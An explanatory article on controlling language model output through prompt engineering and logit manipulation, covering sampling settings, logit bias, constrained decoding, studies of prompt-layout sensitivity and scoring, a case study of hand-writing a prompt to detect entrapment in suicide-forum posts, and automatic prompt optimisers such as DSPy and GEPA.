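# Prompt engineering and logit manipulation for controlling language model outputs, and how they fail

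## How prompts and logit changes act on a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training on very large collections of writing sets its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed when people use the finished model. Most people who build on such a model want its output to be not only plausible but also suited to their purpose, with a polite tone, for example, or prose that a ten-year-old can read, or a format that another program can parse. Two families of methods try to achieve this without changing the weights. Prompt engineering means choosing and revising the input text until the output has the desired properties. Logit manipulation means changing the scores that the model has computed for possible next words, before the next word is chosen.

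Prompt engineering and logit manipulation require far fewer resources than retraining a model. They also fail, and their failures are easier to understand after seeing how a model produces a sentence.

### From text to the next token

A program called a tokenizer first splits the input into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token is usually a word or a piece of a word. A model's full list of tokens is its vocabulary, which often has more than a hundred thousand entries. According to OpenAI's help pages, spaces and capital letters can change how text is split, so "time" with a space before it and "time" without one can be two separate tokens. Tokenizers also differ between models. Anthropic says the one introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 may need up to about 35% more tokens than its predecessor for the same text.

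The network passes the tokens through its layers. At the last position this yields a long vector of numbers, the hidden state $h$, which encodes the whole context up to that point. One final linear step turns the hidden state into scores:

$$z = W h + b$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are weights, and $z$ holds one number for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be negative and means nothing alone; only the differences between logits count. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

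$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "pot", "pan" and "wok", and that after the words "To make soup, you'll need a" their logits were 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities come to about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

A sampling step then draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. This loop runs until the model produces a stop token or the text reaches a length limit (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026). A 300-token answer takes 300 rounds. Each token becomes part of the input for every later round, so one unlikely token early on can change the rest of the answer.

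### Temperature and top-p

Always taking the most probable token works badly for long free-form text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. A search for high-probability continuations ended in a loop that repeated the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish about Bolivian cattle. They traced the gibberish to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each very improbable, which together carry a fair share of the probability. If that tail held 2% of the probability at each step, the chance of drawing from it at least once in 200 steps would be more than 98%.

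Two settings deal with this. Temperature, written $T$, divides every logit before the softmax:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and concentrates probability on the leading tokens, while a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The size of the set varies with the context, typically from one token to about a thousand, whereas top-k sampling always keeps the same number of tokens. The settings have the following effects on the three-token example.

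| Setting | pot | pan | wok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits as computed ($T = 1$) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Temperature 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |

No value is best for every task. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of generation methods, reports a comparison on Meta's Llama 2 models in which none of these rules was clearly best for open-ended writing, while plain temperature sampling usually did best for code and translation. Neither setting changes the order of the tokens, so "pot" leads in every row of the table. Temperature and top-p control how predictable the text is, but not whether it is polite.

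### What a prompt changes

In *The Prompt Report*, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) define a prompt as an input that guides a generative model's output. They describe prompt engineering as a cycle of running the prompt on a set of cases, scoring the outputs, and changing the prompt. A prompt need not contain an instruction. In one example, the first line pairs "Night" with "Noche" and the second stops after "Morning", which is enough to indicate that the model should translate into Spanish. This is usually called in-context learning, though Schulhoff and colleagues caution that "learn" is misleading, since the weights do not change and the skill may come from the training data.

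In a chat product, the developer usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before whatever the user types. OpenAI's reference page for programmers, *Create chat completion*, describes these as instructions that the model should follow regardless of the user's messages. (For its newer models, OpenAI calls them developer messages.) The model is not guaranteed to follow them, because they reach the network as more tokens in the same sequence, and only training gives them more weight than the tokens around them.

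A prompt acts on the model's input, so changing one word changes $h$ and, with it, every logit at every step of the answer. Nobody can calculate in advance by how much, and the only way to find out what a new wording does is to run it. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls the control signal indirect for this reason, and notes that a model can appear to follow an instruction while its text lacks the property the instruction asked for. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that good prompts take expertise and suit only the task at hand, and that small changes of wording or layout can shift a model's performance considerably, a problem called prompt sensitivity. This survey argues for decoding methods, the rules for turning scores into text, but its complaints about prompting are common.

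### What a logit edit changes

Logit manipulation acts between the two equations, after $z$ is computed and before the softmax. In the three-token example, adding 2 to the logit of "wok" makes the logits of "pot", "pan" and "wok" 2, 1 and 2. Their exponentials sum to 17.50, so the probabilities become about 42.2%, 15.5% and 42.2%. "Pot" and "pan" lose probability even though their logits are unchanged, because the three probabilities must add up to 1, but "pot" is still 2.72 times as likely as "pan". In general, adding $\delta$ to one logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by $e^{\delta}$, which is about 7.4 for $\delta = 2$.

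No rewording of a prompt can give a guarantee like that, but the guarantee covers only one draw. Once "wok" is in the text, the model computes its next logits from a sentence about making soup in a wok, and the effect on later text is as hard to predict as that of any other change to the input.

A model can also be controlled through its weights or its hidden states. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on chosen examples, which gives strong control but requires data and computation. Activation editing adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, without changing the weights. It requires access to the network's internals and a choice of layer that differs between architectures.

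### Where the numbers come from

The three main kinds of logit manipulation differ in how they determine which logits to change and by how much.

A developer can change the logits of chosen tokens directly. OpenAI offers this on some of its models through a parameter named logit_bias, which lists tokens and gives each a number between −100 and 100. The system adds that number to the token's logit at every step. A bias of 1 multiplies the token's odds by 2.7, and a bias of −100 effectively bans it. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt is "To reheat the soup, use a" and the developer gives "microwave" a bias of 5, which multiplies its odds by almost 150. OpenAI advises a smaller number if the model starts to repeat the word, which can happen because the bias is just as large in the next sentence, where the word may not fit.

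Nobody can list all the tokens whose logits should be shifted for an attribute such as politeness. A polite sentence and a rude one share most of their words, and which tokens make the difference often depends on what came before. Attribute steering therefore learns the shifts from texts that people have labelled as having or lacking the attribute. Some methods train an additional model on these texts, such as a classifier that estimates how polite a passage is, while An and colleagues only count tokens. A number called the control strength sets how far the learned shifts move the logits.

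The last kind is masking, or constrained decoding. A formal rule, such as a JSON schema (a specification of which fields a piece of structured data must have), determines which tokens may come next. The program sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, which makes those tokens' probabilities exactly zero. If the rule excluded "pot", then "pan" and "wok" would divide the whole probability between them, 73.1% to 26.9%. *Controlling Language Model Generation with NVIDIA's LogitsProcessorZoo* (2024), published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gives a small example. The prompt asks what matters most in a new phone for someone who gets many calls and lists four numbered options, and the program restricts the output to those numbers. The model answers 1, for the battery. The restriction ensured that the answer would be one of the options but didn't affect whether it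 would be sensible.

A fixed bias needs a person to choose the tokens, and a mask needs an exact rule. Only attribute steering needs labelled data, and some versions of it do not. Wang and colleagues describe methods that run a model under two opposed prompts and shift the logits along the difference between the two results, which takes some careful prompt writing but no labels.

All of this requires access to the logits, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has. Customers of the leading closed models have lost some of this control. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless they turn the model's reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow. Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards reject any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, and Anthropic recommends prompting instead. Both companies still let developers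 prescribe the structure of the output, but the prompt is now the main tool for controlling tone and style on these models.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

How well either method works depends heavily on the type of model. A base model is trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may repeat the question, make up more questions, or add background instead of answering, since all of these are reasonable continuations of a page with a question on it. An instruction-tuned model, the type used in chat products, is trained further, typically first on pairs of instructions and good answers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the kind of answer people prefer.

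The further training leaves most token choices unchanged. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had Llama 2's chat version answer 1,000 queries and checked where the base version ranked each token it chose. The token was also the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The differences clustered early in the answer and in words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". When given three worked examples and a system prompt before the question, strong base models matched or beat their tuned counterparts on the team's own test set. These models date from 2023, and developers have since made the later training stages much more extensive. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same method to models trained for reasoning and found that reinforcement learning changed the base model's token choices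 much less than training on worked answers did.

Tuning does, however, make the probabilities much more concentrated. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens, computed as the exponential of the average entropy per token. For the soup example, this number is about 2.3. Tuning cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer from as many as 12 to about 1.2. Yang and colleagues use this to explain why temperature and top-p make so little difference to tuned models, which have few plausible alternatives left to exclude.

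The same arithmetic applies to a bias. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 9% raises it to 42%. If the token starts at 0.1%, because a tuned model assigns nearly all the probability to another token, the same bias raises it to only 0.7%, and a visible effect requires a much greater control strength. Plain instructions work better on tuned models, which are trained to follow them. Any comparison of the two methods therefore depends on the model used. An and colleagues ran theirs on base Llama models, where a plain instruction has the least effect and a bias has the most.

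## The FormatSpread experiment on prompt layout

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested prompt sensitivity by varying only the layout of a prompt (the punctuation after a label, capitalization, line breaks and the numbering of options). They kept the words the same because two wordings seldom mean exactly the same thing, so a model may be right to answer them differently. Few human readers would notice the layout changes. Their program, FormatSpread, searches for the layouts on which a model does best and worst and reports the gap in performance.

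### How the grammar generates equivalent prompts

Each prompt in the experiment consists of an instruction, a few solved examples and the question to answer. A small formal grammar governs the layout of the examples and the question. Its basic unit is a field, made up of a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. The grammar joins fields with a line break, a comma or another connector. It can also number them with digits, letters or Roman numerals, with or without brackets. It can change a label's case but never replaces the label with a synonym, so the meaning stays fixed. A few rules exclude layouts that nobody would write, such as a line break after each label when all the fields share one line. Sclar and colleagues wrote the grammar by hand and checked that it could reproduce the layouts of more than 100 existing tasks.

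The table shows the end of a prompt that asks which of two words comes first in a sentence. The first layout is an example from the paper, and the second uses other values that the grammar allows.

| Part of the prompt | First layout | Second layout |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | `Over the lazy dog` | `Over the lazy dog` |
| Heading | `OPTIONS:` | `options::` |
| Options | `CHOICE (A): lazy; CHOICE (B): dog` | `choice [i]:: lazy, choice [ii]:: dog` |
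| Slot for the answer | `ANSWER:` | `answer::` |

The solved examples change in the same way, and the instruction is to answer "A or B" in one case and "i or ii" in the other.

### How the search finds the best and worst layout

For layouts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and a model's accuracy $m(p_i, D)$ on a dataset $D$, the measure is the spread:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 model runs per task. FormatSpread avoids most of these runs by treating the choice of layout like a choice among slot machines with unknown payouts, a standard problem in statistics. It keeps a probability distribution over each layout's true accuracy. Each distribution starts around the accuracy of the task's original layout and narrows as results come in. In every round, FormatSpread draws one random value from each distribution, picks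 the layout with the highest draw, runs it on a small batch of new questions and updates that layout's distribution. This method, called Thompson sampling, uses most runs on promising layouts but still occasionally tests those with few results. FormatSpread uses half its runs to find the best layout and the other half to find the worst, picking the lowest draw instead.

With 51,200 runs, the search came within 1 accuracy point of the true spread, while dividing the same number of runs evenly among the layouts came within 4 points.

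Improving a layout one change at a time would not have worked. Sclar and colleagues changed one element of a layout, then another, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, the rate expected if the three scores (before the changes, after the first and after the second) were in random order.

### What the experiment found in 2023

The team used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice, and 34 asked the model to sort texts into categories. The team tested Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the open model Falcon 7B in base and instruction-tuned versions, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The solved examples and their order stayed the same throughout, so only the layout could make a difference.

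With only ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest, on Llama 2 13B, was 76. The team then searched 320 layouts on the two most expensive models. Llama 2 70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The paper is famous for the maxima, but each comes from a single task. On half of the tasks, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by no more than 6.4 points between the best and worst of the 320 layouts.

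Tiny formatting changes could have large effects. In one task the model had to name the type of stereotype in a short passage, and removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate this sensitivity to formatting.

There was also no good layout to recommend. A layout that beat another on Llama 2 7B also beat it on Llama 2 13B in only 57% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This inconsistency makes comparisons between models unreliable. When Llama 2 13B or 70B led the other by at least 2 points on one layout, switching to a different layout put the other model ahead by at least 2 points 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a range of scores, although they accept that someone building a product can pick a layout that works.

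A year later, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) observed in *POSIX* that the documents announcing widely used models often still contained no analysis of prompt sensitivity. The omission matters most on benchmarks where the leading models score almost the same, because *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that the effect of the prompt there can be as large as the gap between the models.

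### Results on newer models

All of these models are long obsolete. The closest successor to FormatSpread on somewhat newer models is *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which varied only the character separating the solved examples in a prompt. It tried 30 separators, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the choice of separator had the following effect on instruction-tuned models.

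| Model | Worst separator | Best separator | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% (`&`) | 52% (line break) | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% (`)`) | 80% (`!`) | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42% (`#`) | 65% (`!`) | 23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31% (`?`) | 60% (`!`) | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 33% (`?`) | 79% (`@`) | 46 |

Although GPT-4o looks like the most fragile model here, it was much steadier on 29 of the 30 separators than its spread suggests. Its mean across all 30 was 69%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Results also depended on the test. On ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, the spreads of the four open models were only 1.8 to 10.5 points. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 70B had a spread of 40 points, more than the 8B version's 29.

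A spread compares averages over a whole dataset, and averages can hide a lot. Suppose one prompt gets the first fifty of a hundred questions right and another prompt gets the other fifty. Both score 50%, so the spread is zero, yet the answer to every question depends on the prompt. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) measures this hidden part. For each question, Sadrieh takes the gap between the best and the worst prompt and averages it over all questions. This local gap can never be smaller than the gap between dataset averages, and the share that the averages miss is

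$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between dataset averages}}{\text{average gap per question}}$$

In the example above, $\rho$ is 1. Sadrieh fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion, then tested them on 11 unseen datasets, each with 5 to 15 prompts written by people. The average $\rho$ was 0.54, so more than half of the sensitivity did not show up in the dataset averages. The best prompt for one question was often bad for the next.

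The averages still differed considerably. The gap between the best and worst prompt was 34% of the average score on the larger Llama model and 57% on the smaller one. Scores on the worst prompt can be much lower. Sadrieh cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B Chat scored 9.4% on its worst prompt, about 45 points below its best.

It is unclear whether larger models vary less. Sadrieh's larger models varied less than half as much per question as the small ones, but Sadrieh also trained them differently. Cao and colleagues found slightly more variation in Llama 2 70B than in the 7B version.

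In medicine, a reworded question could do real harm. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, gave 100 medical exam questions to GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models adapted to medicine, first unchanged, then with synonyms, then with rearranged sentences. According to the abstract, models often "break down" when the syntax changes, but the share of valid responses fell only from 98–99% to 93–95%. That share doesn't measure how often a diagnosis changed, and some of the substitutions changed the meaning. One replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope". The results are weak evidence either way, and GPT-3.5 was already old when the study was published.

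### The scoring objection

Some of the measured sensitivity may come from the way researchers mark the answers. A common method searches the output for the expected string, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrased it differently. Another method ignores the output and checks which of the listed options the model assigns the highest probability. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt. They marked the answers by the usual rules where these existed, and also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each response matched the correct answer in meaning.

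On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% under the usual marking rules, depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The AI judge also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent across prompts, raising the average correlation between rankings from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order every time. On a mathematics benchmark where the usual marking program could already recognise equivalent expressions, scores were steady under both methods.

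FormatSpread's own data give the objection some support. The 82.6% score for the stereotype task without colons came from comparing the probabilities of the options. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked whether the output began with the right answer, the ranking of the two layouts reversed, with 61.2% for the one with colons and 33.2% for the one without. This reversal reflects the scoring method more than the model's understanding of the passages. The team also found that low scores under the second method often coincided with outputs that contained none of the valid options.

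But the objection does not explain everything. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. The verdict was the same for all 12 on 73% of the questions, which the team takes as evidence that prompts have minimal impact. On the other 27%, at least one harmless change of prompt changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. These changes largely cancel out in an average, as one would expect from Sadrieh's measure. Sadrieh also read some of the outputs by hand and found that the model kept to the permitted answers but switched between them from prompt to prompt, which no marking rule can explain.

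Using an AI judge does not always remove the variation either. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen-plus answer 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, and another model graded the 132,000 answers from 1 to 100. Grades still varied with the version. This is a less clean test, though, because some versions deliberately added irrelevant background or made the request vaguer.

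The objection therefore applies strongly to claims about benchmark averages but only weakly to claims about individual answers. It may account for part of the spreads that Su and colleagues found, since they used a standard marking program rather than a judge. The distinction can make little practical difference to a developer, because the software that reads a model's output is often as rigid as any marking program. If a change of layout makes the model add a sentence around its answer, the software may fail even though the answer is correct.

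None of these studies tested a current frontier model. The newest commercial models Hua and colleagues used were GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from early 2025. A model that reasons at length before answering may well be less sensitive to small formatting changes, such as an extra colon, but that is a guess.

### Why equivalent prompts diverge inside the model

The hidden state $h$, from which the model computes its logits, clearly reflects the prompt's layout. Sclar and colleagues trained a small classifier on $h$ to identify which of ten layouts a prompt used, and it was right at least 98% of the time on each of the 31 tasks they analysed.

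Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, follow this trace through the layers. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at some layer, $\Delta h$ the difference between them, and $y$ the correct next token. If the model behaves roughly like a straight line between the two states, then

$$|\log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0)| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log P(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

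The first factor on the right is how steeply the log-probability changes with $h$, and the second is the distance between the hidden states. If equivalent prompts led to the same hidden state, the right-hand side would be zero and the log-probability would be the same for both. In an image classifier that Liu and Chu use for comparison, pictures of the same kind of object move closer together through much of the network. But in the language models they tested, which had at most 4 billion parameters, equivalent prompts moved apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. In one comparison on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, typing errors caused the largest shifts, stray spaces and punctuation smaller ones, and paraphrases the smallest. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, since a typing error can split a word into quite different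 tokens.

The inequality gives only an upper limit on the change in the output. Even a large move of $h$ changes nothing if it is in a direction that does not affect $y$. The straight-line approximation also becomes doubtful over long distances. The distances are not directly comparable with those from the image classifier, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1. No two of those vectors could be more than 2 apart, so a distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Hidden states in this type of network usually grow longer from layer to layer, which may explain some of the increase.

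Liu and Chu ran a more direct test by forcing the two hidden states to coincide at a chosen layer, and sensitivity consistently fell. This confirms that the distance between the states matters, though one would expect that on almost any theory. It does not explain why training leaves equivalent prompts apart. Liu and Chu suggest that the models learn each wording separately.

Su and colleagues offer a more concrete mechanism for one case, looking up a key in a list of entries. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on this task ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The model's attention to the right key was 25% higher with line breaks between the entries than with spaces.

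### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to tell the model about the layout. Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt naming the separator, and average accuracy across the separators rose by between 1.5 and 27.9 points, depending on the model and the test. Xie and colleagues built a program that rewrites prompts to include technical terms and explicit directions, which reduced the variation in scores on programming tasks by 40.7%. Part of that reduction probably comes from making vague requests more specific, which changes the task. It is also possible to find a good prompt by hand, but this takes a lot of work.

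With averaging, the developer instead runs several versions of the prompt and takes the most common answer. If three prompts were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. Real errors overlap, so the gain is smaller, and running three prompts takes three times the compute. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, as in multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't suit essays.

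Contextual calibration, one of the methods Sadrieh reviews, corrects the probabilities a model gives to each answer. The developer first replaces the question with an empty placeholder such as "N/A". If the model then gives option A 70% and option B 30%, it evidently leans towards A under this prompt, whatever the question. Suppose a real question yields 60% for A and 40% for B. Dividing these by the placeholder probabilities and rescaling gives 39% and 61%, so the answer changes to B. This is the same as adding a fixed bias to each option's logit, so it uses logit manipulation to correct a weakness of prompting. The method needs a short list of possible answers and access to their probabilities, which OpenAI no longer provides for GPT-6 Astra. A fixed correction also suits a lean that is the same for every question, but much of the sensitivity Sadrieh measured varies between questions.

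Developers can also train a model on many versions of each prompt. Sadrieh tested this on four models, scoring answers by their overlap with the correct one. Mixing prompts at random raised every model's average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on a single prompt, but it did not reliably reduce the variation per question. Sadrieh attributes this partly to conflicts during training. For 57% of the weights in the smaller Llama model, at least two versions of a prompt pushed the weight in opposite directions. Keeping only the pushes in the stronger direction nearly halved the variation per question on the two small models but gave no such advantage on the two large ones. Su and colleagues had no success training a model on varied separators, possibly because their training data contained no prompts with solved examples.

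A consistent answer can still be wrong. Sadrieh examined six questions that the smaller Llama model answered inconsistently after ordinary training. After the modified training, the model answered four of them the same way under every prompt, but one of those four answers was wrong.

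## Writing one prompt by hand in The Prompt Report

Schulhoff and colleagues documented how an expert developed a single prompt by trial and error. The work took about 20 hours and 47 recorded steps, and most of the posts that the best version flagged were still false alarms.

The task was to find signs of entrapment in posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum that offers peer support to people with suicidal thoughts. Entrapment, the feeling of being in an unbearable situation with no way out, is an important warning sign of a suicidal crisis. Two trained coders had labeled 221 posts as showing entrapment or not. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The expert, who was also the paper's lead author, received 121 of the labeled posts to use in developing the prompt. The team held back the other 100 for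 testing.

The team scored each prompt by F1, which combines two measures. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged posts that really show entrapment. Recall, $R$, is the share of posts with entrapment that the model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model that flags every post does not get a high score. If a fifth of the posts show entrapment, such a model has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, and its F1 is 0.33.

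### The 47 steps

The expert spent eight of the steps getting the model to give a label at all. GPT-4 Turbo kept responding to the posts with mental health advice, so the expert switched to GPT-4-32K, which gave one-word answers. Another 32 steps tested prompting techniques. These are the main stages, scored on the development posts that weren't used as examples.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
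|---|---|---|---|
| Description of entrapment | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Description and ten labelled posts | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Description, project email, "explicit only" instruction, one example of faulty reasoning | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| The same without the email | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Description, email pasted twice, "explicit only" instruction, no examples | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| The same with ten labelled posts and reasoning (best prompt) | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
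| Best prompt with the email only once | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Best prompt with the names in the email changed | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Best prompt without the email | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Examples with reasoning helped most. To make them, the expert had the model label a post and then asked it why. If the label was wrong, he told the model the right one and asked it to explain that label instead. Ten posts with such explanations brought F1 to 0.53, but with 20 it fell to 0.49. Writing "Question" instead of "Q" did not help either. Combining the answers from three orderings of the examples gave only 0.36, and two of the orderings produced badly structured answers that needed another prompt to interpret.

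The email described the aims of the project, and the expert had pasted it in as background. He accidentally pasted it in twice. When he later removed the duplicate from the best prompt, F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.45, and replacing the names in the email with random ones had the same effect. Schulhoff and colleagues could not explain either result and called prompting a "black art".

Some of this may be luck. The same prompt's F1 could vary by up to 0.04 between runs, even at temperature zero. Judging by the first prompt's scores, at most 30 of the 121 development posts showed entrapment, so the drop in recall from 0.86 to 0.74 is at most four posts. The expert had also chosen the best prompt because it scored highest among dozens. A prompt chosen that way has usually had some good luck, so almost any change to it is likely to lower its score.

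A more serious mistake did not show up in the scores. Because the model flagged too many posts, the expert told it to flag only those whose writers explicitly said they felt trapped. Clinical experts who looked at the posts found that people often express entrapment indirectly, so the instruction was wrong. F1 was also a poor guide because it weighs precision and recall equally, although missing a person at risk is probably worse than a false alarm. Schulhoff and colleagues conclude that prompt engineers need regular contact with people who know the subject.

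### Prompt work in product teams

The entrapment prompt is a single case, but other accounts of prompt writing are similar. For *Building Your Own Product Copilot*, Parnin, Soares and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 software engineers, 14 of them at Microsoft, who were adding language-model assistants to their products. Most had started by trying out prompts in an online playground, and one called the work "more of an art than a science". Another said that experimenting took the most time without the right tools. One team spent a long time trying to make a model list a project's files as structured data. It eventually gave up and wrote code to read the text diagram that the model tended to produce instead.

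The engineers also had trouble keeping track of prompts. As prompts grew, they split them into libraries of instructions, examples and templates, which their software assembled for each request. They had to search the logs to find out what text the model had received. They kept the pieces under version control but had no system that continuously checked how well the prompts performed, so it was hard to judge the effect of a small edit or a change of model. Parnin and colleagues deliberately left out people with extensive machine learning experience and did not measure hours, so the interviews show that the labour was common in 2023 but not how much time it took.

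### Automatic prompt optimisation

Much of this trial and error follows a routine that a program can take over. In automatic prompt optimisation, a language model proposes several prompts, and the program runs each of them on a set of examples and scores the outputs. It keeps the best prompts, has a model rewrite them, and repeats the process until the budget runs out. If the score is an average over $n$ examples, the program is looking for

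$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p \in C} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(M(p, x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $C$ is the set of prompts tried, $M(p, x_i)$ is the model's output for example $x_i$ under prompt $p$, $y_i$ is the label, and $s$ compares the output with the label.

DSPy (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) is an early system of this kind that replaces handwritten prompts with short programs. The developer specifies only the input and output, as in "question -> answer", and supplies training examples and a metric. DSPy then runs the program on the examples and adds the runs that pass the metric to the prompt as worked examples. With GPT-3.5, this raised accuracy from 33% to 82% on mathematical word problems and from 32% to 46% on questions that require combining several documents. The final programs also had extra steps, such as reasoning before answering, so better prompts account for only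 part of the gain.

Schulhoff and colleagues also ran DSPy on the entrapment task. Over 16 iterations, it tried different selections of labelled posts and model-written examples. The best prompt reached an F1 of 0.548 on the 100 test posts, with a precision of 0.385 and a recall of 0.952. These figures are consistent with a model that found 20 of the 21 posts with entrapment and wrongly flagged 32 others. The prompt included neither the email nor the mistaken instruction, and it did much better on the test posts than the expert's prompts.

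DSPy's 0.548 shouldn't be compared with the expert's 0.53, because the expert's score comes from the development posts and a different version of GPT-4. Missing just one more post would also have lowered DSPy's score to 0.53. Schulhoff and colleagues had the most success when they combined the automatic search with some revision by hand.

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a newer optimiser, relies less on examples and more on written instructions. It starts with a simple prompt and revises it in a loop. In each round, it runs a prompt on a small batch of training questions. A language model then reads the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler error, and writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates. At the end, it returns the candidate with the best average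 validation score.

For each validation question, GEPA records which prompts score highest. The more questions a prompt leads on, the more likely GEPA is to revise it next. A prompt that is mediocre overall can therefore still be chosen if it solves some questions that the others fail, and what makes it useful can carry over into later prompts. On four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, this rule gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average.

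One starting prompt did little more than tell the model to turn a question and a summary into a search query. GEPA's version explains that the first search has usually covered one part of the question and that the query should target the missing part. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

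Across six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 and Qwen3 8B's from 45.2 to 54.9. MIPROv2, the leading optimiser before it, gained 5.6 and 2.6 points. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA needed about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per task, mostly to score candidates for selection.

### The scoring set

An optimiser saves a person most of the trial and error, but it needs examples and a way to score them. Attribute steering at the logits similarly needs labelled data. The expert used the 121 labelled posts too, so the entrapment exercise does not show that a program needs more data than a person. But people can write a usable prompt without labels by reading a few outputs and judging them, while an optimiser relies only on the score. DSPy maximised F1 on the entrapment posts, although F1 was the wrong measure for the purpose. Another model can do the scoring where there are no labels, but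 then the optimiser adapts the prompt to whatever that model scores highly.

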